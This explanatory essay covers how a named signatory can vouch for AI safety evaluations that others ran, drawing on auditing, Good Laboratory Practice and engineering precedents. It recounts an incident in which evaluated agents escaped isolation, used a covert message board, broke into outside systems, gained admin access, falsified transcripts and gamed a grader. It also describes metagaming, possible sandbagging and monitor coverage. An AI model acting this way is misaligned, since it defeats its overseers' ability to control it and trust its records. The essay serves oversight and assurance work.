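# Signing for AI Safety Evaluations That Others Ran

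## What it means to sign for a safety evaluation someone else ran

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model has a dangerous capability or tendency, or whether a safeguard works. Companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and report the results in a system card, a public document about the model's evaluations and safeguards. Regulators, customers and the company's own board then act on the results, mostly without repeating any of the tests. They are relying parties, meaning that they depend on someone's word that the result is correct.

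At a large AI developer, the person with the authority to release a model is seldom the test runner (the person, contractor or automated system that carries out or grades the evaluation). The signatory, the named individual who signs for the result, may have seen only a summary of the test.

A signatory may be signing an attestation, which states that specified facts are true or that specified criteria were met. The signature may also be a sign-off, which approves a decision such as the release of a model. One signature can serve as both, and then a reader cannot tell how much the signatory has promised. Financial reporting has dealt with this problem for decades and offers two useful precedents: the officer certification in the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and ISAE 3000, an international standard for auditors.

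### From test to signature

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 1, 2026) for its language model Claude Mythos 5.1 contains an unusually detailed public example. The company wanted to know whether the model could help a well-resourced team create new chemical or biological weapons. Under its frontier AI framework (a developer's published rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk), a model crosses the CB-2 threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to such weapons.

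Nobody can safely test that directly, so evaluators use stand-ins. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that they then have to show that the stand-in tracks the real danger. Anthropic worked with a biotechnology company, Dyno Therapeutics, on a harmless stand-in. The participant receives RNA sequences, each with a numerical score, but is not told what the score measures. The task is to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Dyno had given this task to 57 people since 2018, so there was a human baseline. Some detail is already lost before anyone runs the test, because the threshold concerns an entire weapons program and the task covers one early skill. Anthropic describes the task as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient."

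Anthropic's staff ran the test. They gave the model eight attempts, each with a graphics processor, up to two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The human participants had two to three hours. These settings can decide the result. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, estimates from token prices and scientists' wages that each human attempt had two to ten times the resources of each model attempt. If so, the test may understate what the model can do.

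Dyno graded the model's work with the rubric it applies to human candidates. One score measured how well the predictions correlated with the true values, and another measured how well the best new design worked. On prediction, the model beat the 90th-percentile human score, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. Anthropic summarized this as a finding that the model "matches the top US labor-market performers" at this kind of task.

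Anthropic determined that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, although the evidence above makes it sound close. It gave more weight to red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to get harmful help from a model. The experts rated the model's usefulness from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Reviewers reported few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only a specialist would catch, and Anthropic judged that these weaknesses kept the model below the threshold.

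The executive summary reduces all of this to a statement that the model falls short of the threshold, a judgment the company holds "with some uncertainty." It omits the RNA task and the chemist's zero. According to the summary of findings, every evaluation ran on the final snapshot (a snapshot is a copy of the model saved at some point in training). But according to the detailed account of the biology tests, several scores came from an earlier snapshot without safeguards, which the red teamers also generally used. An executive who relied on the natural reading of the summary would have signed for a mistake about which model people had tested.

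Anthropic then made the model generally available as Claude Fable 5.1, with the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version, and gave vetted users access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1. The sentence that settles the threshold question begins "We have determined," with no individual's name attached. Developers do have people for this job. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) traces a comparable decision in an earlier Anthropic system card to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and describes how OpenAI compiles test results into a report for an internal Safety Advisory Group.

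The Mythos 5.1 card runs to more than 200 pages, and few relying parties will read them all, so some summarizing is unavoidable. Samadi proposes a sensible test: a reader should be able to reconstruct the main steps from task to result, from result to threshold, and from threshold to the judgment about remaining risk. His example of the difficulty is OpenAI's GPT-4o. People remember its "Medium" label for persuasion, but voice was rated low risk and text only marginally crossed the threshold.

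### Result, procedure and decision

Suppose an executive signs a page headed "Mythos 5.1 biology evaluation." The signature could stand behind any of these sentences:

- Mythos 5.1 predicted the RNA scores better than the 90th-percentile human participant.
- Staff ran the RNA task eight times within the stated budget, and Dyno graded the outputs with the rubric it uses for human candidates.
- Mythos 5.1 cannot replace scarce weapons expertise, so releasing it with the present safeguards is justified.

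Anyone who signs the opening sentence vouches for a result, which can turn out to be false however careful the signatory was. Signing the sentence about the eight runs means vouching for a procedure. A signatory with no biology can check that sentence against records, which makes it the easiest of the three to sign honestly and the least informative. Signing the sentence about release means vouching for a decision. That covers both the result and the procedure, and it also requires the signatory to judge whether the tests were the right ones and how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle.

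Any one of these can hold without the others. Staff can follow a procedure exactly and still get a misleading score if the procedure gave the model too few tokens. A correct score can also suggest a different decision from the one made, as it did here, where the model performed near the top of the human range but was found to be "below threshold." And a decision can still be justified when one of the tests is flawed. One of Anthropic's automated evaluations checked whether models could design DNA that gets past the screening done by gene-synthesis companies. Anthropic reports that the automatic grader may fail valid answers and pass designs that would not work, and it plans to drop the test. Its CB-2 reasoning does not depend on that score.

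Results also differ in how hard they are to vouch for. A single success shows that a model can do something, but repeated failures don't quite show that it can't, because a better prompt or better tools might have worked. Samadi notes that OpenAI's framework treats the result of a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on those abilities. Most reassuring statements in system cards are claims that a model cannot do something, and these are the claims relying parties most want somebody to sign.

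Auditors separate promises about procedure from other promises. In an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, the accountant carries out a list of steps and reports the results. Under the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), this does not count as assurance. Certifying a system as safe is at the other extreme, and the AI Security Institute judged, in a piece written before February 2025, that the science was too young for independent evaluations to do that. Evaluation has advanced considerably since then, but Anthropic still describes getting the most scientific help out of a model as "challenging and error-prone," even for experts.

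### The parts of an attestation

A usable attestation states its subject, the criteria, the date and model version, the signatory's basis of knowledge, the strength of the assurance, and any exceptions. If any of these is missing, readers will make their own assumption about it, usually a generous one.

The subject of the statement, meaning what it is about, is easy to get wrong. The IAASB separates the "underlying subject matter" (here, what the model can do) from the "subject matter information" (the reported outcome of measuring it). A signatory may have excellent grounds to vouch for the reported score but poor grounds to vouch for what the model can do.

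Under ISAE 3000, the criteria (the benchmarks for the judgment) must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the intended readers. CB-2 is public and understandable enough. Its reliability is more doubtful, if reliable means that different evaluators would reach similar answers. Three chemists applied the same rubric to the same model, and one of them gave it the lowest possible rating. Criteria also differ between companies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets the developers' wording side by side. OpenAI's "High" level for biology concerns help to novices in making known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft's "High" also covers help to a PhD-level expert with a novel threat, so "below High" means something different at each company.

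The date and version matter because models and documents both change. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses its red teamers saw were somewhat worse in the earlier snapshot than in the model it released. If so, the evaluation understated the released model's risk, because those weaknesses were the reason for finding the model below the threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly lowers its confidence. Ten weeks later the company announced a replacement model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and a signature on the old evaluation does not apply to the new model. Documents can change even faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is dated April 7. The next day, the company removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of an outside evaluator's findings. *Frontier AI Auditing*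 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that every audit finding state its assumptions and the conditions under which it is valid, and that it lapse automatically when they no longer hold.

The basis of knowledge is how the signatory came to believe the statement. They may have watched the test, regraded a sample of the answers, read the full write-up or heard about it in a meeting, and a signature alone doesn't show which. Exceptions are the known gaps, which auditors introduce with the words "except for." An honest certificate for the biology tests would have needed the words "except for the red teaming, which used an earlier snapshot."

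### The Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, clause by clause

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after accounting scandals at Enron and other large companies. Section 302 requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to each certify every annual and quarterly report. They do not keep the books themselves, so the certificate is an example of how to sign for other people's work. The middle column below condenses the six clauses in the U.S. Code (2010), and the right-hand column adapts each to a biology evaluation. "Material" means important enough to affect a reader's decision.

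| Clause | What the officer certifies | An equivalent for a biology evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The officer has reviewed the report. | I have read the whole biology chapter, including the test conditions. |
| 2 | Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing whose absence would mislead. | Based on my knowledge, the scores, settings and model versions are correct, and no missing result would change a reader's view. |
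| 3 | Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial information fairly presents the company's condition in all material respects. | Based on my knowledge, the chapter gives a fair picture of what the model can do. |
| 4 | The officers are responsible for internal controls, designed them so that others in the company bring them material information, evaluated them within the 90 days before the report, and presented their conclusions. | I am responsible for how test results reach me. I set up the process so that bad news gets through, I have checked lately that it does, and my conclusions are in the report. |
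| 5 | The officers have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them. | I have told the board and the outside evaluators about known weaknesses in our testing and about any tampering with results. |
| 6 | The officers have indicated whether the controls changed significantly after they evaluated them. | The report states what has changed in our testing process since I checked it. |

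The phrase "based on the officer's knowledge," which becomes "based on my knowledge" in the certificate itself, appears only in clauses 2 and 3. The officer therefore promises an honest belief that the report is true. If the report is wrong because a subordinate hid an error well, the certificate may still be true.

Taken alone, that qualifier would reward executives for not asking. Clause 4 remedies this by omitting it. The officers vouch outright for the channel through which others inform them, so an officer who pleads "nobody told me" is close to admitting that the channel failed. *SOX302 Certifications* (2020), a law firm's note, points out that the certificate leaves officers little room to disclaim knowledge of what their company disclosed.

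Clause 3 is worth copying for a different reason. It makes the officer answer for a false impression even if every line of the report is accurate. This may be the most valuable of the six clauses for system cards, where the usual danger is a correct label on top of mixed evidence. It is also the hardest to carry over, because biologists don't have agreed rules for measuring how much a chatbot helped them, as accountants do for measuring a company's profit.

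The officers who sign the certificate vouch for a result to the best of their knowledge, and for a procedure without that qualification. They don't certify that business decisions, such as the year's acquisitions, were wise. A developer that used the same text would still need a separate sign-off on the decision to release.

In practice, officers protect themselves by relying on sub-certifications, which are signed statements from subordinates or contractors. According to *SOX302 Certifications*, the legal duty under section 302 still falls only on the two top officers, not on the employees who sign sub-certifications.

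### Reasonable and limited assurance

An officer's certificate is still the company vouching for itself. In auditing, assurance comes from an independent practitioner who examines the company's claim and reports on it to the people who will use it. The IAASB recognizes two levels of assurance, defined by how much risk there is that the practitioner approves a claim that is materially wrong.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces this risk to "an acceptably low level" and states a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a greater risk and states only whether anything came to light that suggests a material error. The standard's definitions attach no percentage to either. Applied to the Mythos 5.1 finding, the two conclusions would run roughly as follows:

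- Reasonable: in our opinion, the developer's statement that the model falls below CB-2 is correct in all material respects.
- Limited: based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially wrong.

A hurried reader will mistake a limited-assurance conclusion for a reasonable-assurance one. The limited conclusion could be literally true even if the auditor barely looked, so ISAE 3000 requires enough work to raise readers' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential." The report must also disclose that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. An auditor who finds something suspicious must keep investigating until the matter is settled.

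The work also differs. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner may rely on questioning staff and checking that the numbers look plausible, and may examine fewer items. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner must also evaluate the design of the relevant internal controls, confirm that they exist by some means besides asking, and test whether they work effectively wherever the conclusion depends on them. In company accounts, for example, an audit gives reasonable assurance and a review gives limited assurance, as set out in the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

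Anthropic has disclosed neither kind for its biology finding. Outsiders took a large part in the testing. Dyno graded the RNA task, and Frontier Design Group ran a tabletop exercise with biologists. But running part of a test is different from giving assurance on the conclusion someone else draws from it. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, on the public evidence, that the model probably falls below CB-2. It also notes that the finding may rely on fewer than ten experts, and objects that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party check of it.

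An auditor probably can't yet give reasonable assurance that a frontier model cannot do something, because no one can infer much from failed attempts. But under ISAE 3000, an auditor may give separate conclusions on separate aspects of a subject, at different levels of assurance. An auditor might give reasonable assurance that the tests ran as described and the scores are correct, and only limited assurance that the model falls below the threshold. Separate conclusions would be more honest than a single verdict and more useful to a regulator.

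### Authority without first-hand knowledge

All of this wording reflects a gap between the signatory, who has authority but only second-hand knowledge, and the people who ran the tests, who know the results first-hand but often have no authority. Dyno's graders know how good the RNA designs were, and the third chemist knows why the model deserved a zero. None of them decides whether to release the model, and the person who does may never speak to them.

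Giving the signatory more documents helps only so much, because the signatory may lack the expertise to understand them. Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while users who did not carried them forward. An executive given red-team transcripts is in much the same position as the second group. Automation makes the problem worse, because a grading program that runs the tests cannot give a sub-certification. The engineer closest to it can vouch for the setup, but perhaps not for any of the individual grades.

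Under ISAE 3000, an assurance standard that auditors use, the partner in charge must be able to take enough part in an outside expert's work to accept responsibility for the conclusion. If the report mentions the expert, it may not imply that the practitioner is any less responsible. Amendments by the IAASB (2026) on the use of external experts apply to assurance engagements that begin on or after December 15, 2026. These rules don't give the partner the expert's knowledge, but they are a strong reason to acquire some of it.

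Having only the test runner sign would not solve the problem either. A test runner can vouch for a score and the steps that produced it, but has no standing to decide how much risk the public should bear. It is more workable to have at least two people sign. Somebody close to the test signs for the result and the procedure, and somebody senior signs for the decision and for how information passes between the two. In the Mythos 5.1 case, the signer close to the test might well have caught the error about snapshots, since whoever loaded the model for the red teamers presumably knew which one it was.

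## What a signatory must check before signing

An executive about to sign for Anthropic's red-teaming result on Mythos 5.1 could have found out about the earlier snapshot by supervising the work, reading the raw logs, repeating part of the test, asking someone uninvolved to inspect it, or getting a signed statement from the person who loaded the model. These methods turn up different mistakes, and a signatory facing a release date won't have time to do them all thoroughly.

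### Where a signatory's knowledge comes from

Supervision is most useful before the first run, when somebody has to choose the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the grading rule. A signatory who approves those choices in writing can later check the report against them. A signatory who supervises during the test can also catch small decisions that never appear in a report, such as a tester restarting runs that crashed. They will catch much less overnight, when a large evaluation may have thousands of agents (models that act through software tools with little human direction) running. A supervisor who chose a weak prompt will also have trouble noticing that it is weak.

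The main raw log of an AI evaluation is the transcript, which records the model's instructions, actions, tool outputs and often its written reasoning during one run. A score of zero looks the same whether the model lacked the skill, refused to help, ran out of tokens or had a broken tool. Reading the transcript usually shows which of these happened. But a reader can't see what the system didn't log, and needs to know enough about biology or hacking to recognize a good answer that the grader marked as a failure.

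Re-performance means repeating part of a test, or regrading part of its output, to see whether the reported result holds. Regrading takes little work and reveals careless grading. Rerunning the test takes more work and reveals results that depended on luck or on a setting nobody wrote down. A rerun that uses the original setup will repeat any flaws in that setup. Models answer differently on different attempts, so the signatory should decide beforehand how much difference to tolerate. A model with an even chance of solving a task will succeed three times or fewer in ten attempts about 17% of the time, so a drop from five successes to three is little evidence of a mistake.

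In an independent quality check, someone who took no part in the test compares the plan, the records and the draft report. This person can readily find where a report departs from the data, as Anthropic's summary did on the snapshots, but doesn't normally ask whether the test was worth running.

A sub-certification can capture knowledge that nobody recorded. It works best when it is narrow and first-hand. For the red teaming, it might read: "I loaded this snapshot on these dates. We left out two sessions, for these reasons. I know of no other departure from the plan." If the statement is broader, such as "the biology chapter is accurate," a manager may be tempted to sign it relying on somebody else's certificate, and it is then possible that nobody in the chain checked the work. Even a good sub-certification omits whatever its signer doesn't know, and it may omit what a junior employee is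 reluctant to tell an executive who wants to release the model.

The signatory should collect sub-certifications soon after the test ends, before starting their own checks, because the exceptions in them show which transcripts to read and which runs to repeat.

### The division of labor in Good Laboratory Practice

Laboratories that test the safety of chemicals have divided this work among several signatories for more than 40 years. They follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a quality system for safety studies of drugs, pesticides, food additives and similar products outside human trials. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, wrote the international principles so that one country could rely on another's test data. They appear in its *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998). The FDA's *Good Laboratory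 Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (21 CFR Part 58) is the American counterpart for drugs and food.

Both sets of rules put one named scientist, the study director, in charge of each study as the "single point of study control." The study officially starts on the date the director signs the plan and ends on the date the director signs the final report. Under the OECD principles, the director signs the report to accept responsibility for the validity of the data and to state how far the study complied with GLP. The principles do not include the phrase "based on my knowledge," which protects a chief executive under Sarbanes-Oxley. That seems fair, because the director has had authority over the work since before there was any data.

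When a study covers several sites, a principal investigator may supervise a delegated phase, but the study director can't delegate responsibility for the whole study. Contributing scientists sign and date reports on their own parts, and the American rule, as FindLaw reproduces it, requires the final report to include these reports. A regulator reading a GLP report can therefore see who vouched for what, whereas sub-certifications under Sarbanes-Oxley usually stay inside the company. Under OECD guidance, in a bilingual edition from the Japanese quality assurance society JSQA (2021), the study director should keep in touch with the other scientists during the study and evaluate their reports, rather than just collect their signatures.

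A separate quality assurance group, whose members cannot take part in the study they inspect, signs a more modest statement. It lists what they inspected, when they inspected it, and when they reported their findings to management and the study director. Under the OECD principles, the statement also confirms that the final report reflects the raw data. The FDA requires the group to check this too, but the signed statement only has to give the dates. The group does not vouch for the chemical's safety, but readers can use the list to see whether it inspected a particular step, such as the tissue analysis.

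These inspectors are independent of the study, but they report to the laboratory's management. Government inspectors provide the outside check.

An AI developer could copy the arrangement fairly easily. A senior evaluator would act as study director, the biologists and outside graders would sign for their parts, and staff from another team would inspect. The executive who approves the release would still sign separately. Inspectors with little time could start with the grading and the decisions to exclude runs, where a mistake would do the most damage. The OECD's *Quality Assurance and GLP*, the newer guidance on inspections, takes a similar risk-based approach.

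The GLP rule on identifying test chemicals would have helped Anthropic. When a sponsor supplies the chemical, the sponsor and the laboratory must have a way to verify its identity, and in all but short studies the laboratory keeps a sample from each batch. The equivalent for a model is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. If each transcript had included the hash, an inspector could have spotted the earlier snapshot in minutes.

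However, a laboratory can comply fully with GLP and still run the wrong test, because GLP governs only how people plan, perform, record and report a study. Toxicologists have standard test guidelines for many kinds of study, but AI evaluators have few equivalents, so a GLP-style signature would give less assurance on an AI evaluation than on a toxicology study.

### The engineer's seal

American engineers have a stricter rule about who may sign. State licensing laws generally let a professional engineer seal plans only if the engineer was in "responsible charge" of the work, meaning direct control and personal supervision. The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers also forbids engineers to sign plans they did not direct, or plans in a field where they lack competence. An engineer can lose their license for plan stamping, which means sealing a stranger's finished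 drawings for a fee.

On a large project, the code allows one engineer to coordinate and seal the whole if the engineers who prepared each technical segment have signed and sealed it. GLP's arrangement is similar but adds a separate quality group. Some states also let an engineer adopt a predecessor's sealed plans, but only after redoing all the work behind them, which substitutes for having supervised it.

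An executive who receives a finished system card on Thursday and signs it on Friday would not meet the standard of responsible charge. That standard would bar most executives from signing for evaluation results, though they could still sign for the decision to release. I think it is right to bar them from signing for results, but responsible charge can't be the only rule, because an outside auditor is never in charge of a developer's tests. Auditors have their own rules for relying on other people's work.

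### How many transcripts to read

Suppose a developer has a very large set of transcripts and 2% of the grades are wrong. If the signatory regrades 30 transcripts chosen at random, the chance that all 30 were graded correctly is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so the check will more likely than not miss the problem. To bring the chance of missing every error below 5%, the signatory has to regrade at least 149 transcripts.

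If a share *p* of the grades is wrong, a random sample of *n* transcripts contains no wrong grades with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of grades that are wrong | Chance that 30 transcripts contain no errors | Transcripts needed to get that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 2% | 55% | 149 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 97% | 2,995 |

Put the other way round, 30 clean transcripts only let the signatory say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 9.5%.

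The arithmetic assumes that the reader recognizes every error. If the reader notices only half of them, a 2% error rate behaves like a 1% rate, and the signatory needs 299 transcripts instead of 149. It also assumes a random sample, so the team that ran the test shouldn't pick the transcripts.

For dangerous capabilities, the bottom row of the table is the most worrying. If a model succeeds once in a thousand runs and the grader marks that run as a failure, the claim that the model cannot do the task may be false. A signatory is more likely to find that run by reading every near miss, the longest runs and any case on which graders disagreed than by reading runs at random. Estimating the error rate takes a separate random sample, because including the hand-picked runs would bias the estimate.

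Suppose a signed result depends on five conditions: staff loaded the right model, they ran the planned setup, the logs are complete, the grades are correct, and the report matches the grades. If each condition has a 95% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Five people could each sign a sub-certification with reasonable confidence, and the executive relying on all five would still have a defective result almost one time in four. To raise the overall chance to 95%, each condition must be about 99% reliable.

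The 77% figure assumes that the links fail independently, which is a strong assumption. The chain is 95% reliable if the links always fail together, perhaps because one rushed team handled all of them, and 75% reliable if they never do. So 77% is near the bottom of the possible range, but the signatory usually can't tell where in that range the real chain falls, and so can't count on it being more reliable.

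Shared weaknesses do more harm when two people check the same link. Two graders who each miss 20% of errors will together miss only 4% if their misses are independent, but the full 20% if they miss the same errors.

### Faults that every transcript shares

Reading more transcripts helps only with errors that vary from one transcript to the next. If staff gave the model too few tokens in every run, every transcript accurately records the model running out of tokens. A signatory could read 30, 149 or all of them and find no departure from the procedure. A wrong grading rule is just as hard to detect, because anyone who regrades with the same rule will reproduce the mistake and report perfect agreement.

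OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation, had this kind of fault. Each task gives the model software with a known weakness, which it must exploit to retrieve a "flag," a piece of data that serves as proof of the break-in. The published version also requires that the model used the intended weakness, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own grader did not check this. An agent could pass by working out the flag from public code, without breaking into anything, and regrading by the company's rule would have confirmed the pass every time.

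Some of the tasks may also have been impossible. Before July 2026, none of OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. If all 198 are impossible, a perfect hacker would score only 78%, and a reader who takes 100% as the ceiling will underestimate every model. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended weakness, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That would be about 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks.

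These figures are hard to reconcile. If at least 270 tasks cannot be solved as intended, OpenAI's models still produced correct answers to about 70 of them. The creators' estimate may be too high, or the models may have obtained some flags by a route that the grader did not check. Anyone signing for an ExploitGym score should want to know which explanation is right.

To find a shared fault, the signatory has to get someone to change the procedure. A second team can try a few tasks with its own prompts and a bigger budget. An expert can judge some answers without seeing the rubric, and staff can mix answers of known quality in with those being graded. Someone can also give the test to a person, or another model, already known to have the skill; if they fail, the test is broken. Samadi's essay on evaluation claims recounts that when Google DeepMind tested defenses against malicious instructions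 hidden in material that a model processes, attacks that did not adapt to the defense could give false confidence. Repeating the same attacks would not have corrected that.

### The record an evaluation needs

All of these checks depend on records. The FDA's definition of raw data covers whatever is "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the report," and an AI evaluation needs a record that meets the same standard. Published material falls well short of it. Brundage and colleagues observe that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

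A signatory should be able to find at least the following:

- Model version. The exact snapshot, its hash, and which safeguards were switched on. Samadi points out that a result obtained with safeguards describes the whole system, and readers may wrongly credit the model alone.
- Prompts. Every instruction the model received, plus the harness, which is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. After the July incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold under the harness and system prompt it uses for ChatGPT.
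- Tools. What the model could use, and what those tools could reach, including the internet and any service shared with other runs.
- Compute budget. Tokens, time, hardware and attempts per task, along with the budget of any human comparison group.
- Grader. The person or program that graded, the version, the exact rule, and how often the grader disagreed with experts.
- Excluded runs. Which runs staff left out, who decided, why, and whether they had already seen the scores.
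- Deviations. Every departure from the plan and its likely effect on the result.
- Failed attempts. Unsuccessful runs, and abandoned versions of the test. Trying twenty prompts and reporting the best is good practice in a capability test. Trying twenty grading rules and reporting the most reassuring one is not, and without the abandoned versions a signatory can't tell that it happened.

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) has useful rules for recording changes to a study. The study director must justify and sign any intended change to the study plan, called an amendment, and assess the damage done by any unintended departure from it, called a deviation. Staff may correct raw data, but they must leave the old entry visible and record the date, the reason and their name. Corrections to a finished report also need a signed amendment that gives the reason. Most software teams already have tools that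 could do all this, but they would need to apply them to evaluation results as strictly as they do to code.

The record must also let outsiders repeat the evaluation. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template, would have developers give independent evaluators access to the most capable versions of a model, including versions with minimal safeguards, and to its reasoning traces. Without that access, an evaluator who gets a lower score can't tell whether the developer's result was wrong or the safeguards lowered the score.

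### The OpenAI evaluations of July 2026

A model can also act in ways its testers did not intend. In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, with some safeguards off so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. OpenAI meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in an internal service for installing software. They also got onto the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

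Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

Anyone certifying the scores cannot assume that the runs were separate, because the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, including ways to derive the flags. Eight attempts by agents that share notes are not independent. Their score reflects what the group did together, so the usual margins of error don't apply.

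The transcripts were unreliable too. The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had found the flag, so they researched ways to falsify the transcripts. METR found false records of tool use in about 7% of them. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL," but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST." Every case METR found was a small and obvious trial, and METR can't rule out subtler ones. At a rate of 7%, even a reader who could recognize every false record would find none in a random sample of 30 transcripts about 11% of the time.

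Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, partly because the agents' working environments had reset. A signatory therefore needs to compare the transcripts with a second log, kept where the tested model cannot reach it. Keeping a log out of reach has become hard, because by July 19 agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Staff had noticed trouble well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board, and saw agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On June 27, according to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. After an outage, the company took the service offline on July 5 and fixed some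 of the weaknesses, but the leaders of that response did not understand why the message board mattered. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

GLP requires study personnel to report any deviation directly to the study director. Sub-certifications might also have helped. If someone had asked the June 27 responders to list every known departure from the isolation plan, the message board would have been an obvious item to include. But a signatory who asked only the people running ExploitGym might have missed the sighting in May, which happened during OpenAI's training runs, according to its technical report. Sub-certifications should therefore also come from the security staff and anyone else who handles alerts.

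OpenAI had automated monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they were not running on these evaluations. The company later tested its current monitoring system on the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A signatory should ask whether the monitors were running, and should see every alert and how staff responded.

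The agents also knew they were being tested. OpenAI calls reasoning about the evaluation itself "metagaming," and here it made the agents behave worse. Many already had the right flag but kept attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that OpenAI's grader never made. A model that recognizes a test could also hold back if it expected a high score to bring restrictions, and its low score would then look like reassuring evidence that it lacked the ability. Someone should search the models' reasoning for mentions of graders and evaluators, and compare the runs that contain them with the rest. That was easy in July because the agents seemed unconcerned that a scorer might read their reasoning, but signatories can't count on this with later models.

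### When AI does the checking

METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people could not read all of those in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and wrote more than a thousand pages. METR describes the agents as often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice some of these mistakes for a while. They tried to spot-check the work, but the agents' reports were often as hard to interpret as the transcripts.

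The analysis agents also described the attacking agents' conduct too favorably. One agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent-looking description, and the agent that wrote this up for METR did not make clear that the description was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR used for the analysis, was also one of the two models in the attack, where it accounted for about 5% of the agents. METR saw no specific sign that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident it would have noticed a lie.

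Results also varied greatly with the instructions given to the AI grader. A narrow reading of "interested in tampering with transcripts" gave at least 20% of agents, while looser criteria that also covered some other tampering with the scorer gave about 50%. Both may be accurate counts of different things, but a signatory who sees only the percentage cannot tell which criteria produced it.

An AI grader is best treated as a measuring instrument. Before the test, experts grade a set of transcripts that includes hard cases and known cheating, and staff measure how often the AI grader disagrees with them. This would expose weaknesses like the one in METR's search for falsified tool use, which missed cases the investigators already knew about. The grader should preferably be a different model from the one under test, since a model grading itself may miss the same things or grade too favorably.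 Running the same grader twice adds little because both runs have the same blind spots. Under GLP, the study director must ensure that the computer systems used in a study have been validated, and the engineer responsible for an AI grader could sign for its validation. People still need to read the runs that the conclusion depends on.

METR also made a check that any signatory could copy. OpenAI had supplied the transcripts, so the investigators needed to know whether any were missing. They drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because this check starts from a separate record, it can reveal missing transcripts, which a spot check of the supplied transcripts cannot do. A developer could do the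 same with its computing bills or the logs of the system that launches runs, picking entries at random and asking for the transcript of each.

Some gaps remained. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence otherwise, but this was still a sub-certification from the company under investigation. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident. This was a sensible security measure, but it prevented METR from rerunning the model, which would have been the most direct form of re-performance.

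The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR acknowledges a full investigation of an incident like this could take weeks or months. A signatory who can't wait that long can sign a narrower statement. For the July runs, an honest certificate might state which models OpenAI tested, on which dates and with which grading rule. It could not present the scores as the work of isolated agents, and it would have to list the missing activity and the falsified records as exceptions.

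## How AI developers approve and record evaluation results

AI developers already have procedures for presenting evaluation results to someone who can stop a release. These procedures work well for reaching a decision, but much less well for getting a named person to state that the results are correct.

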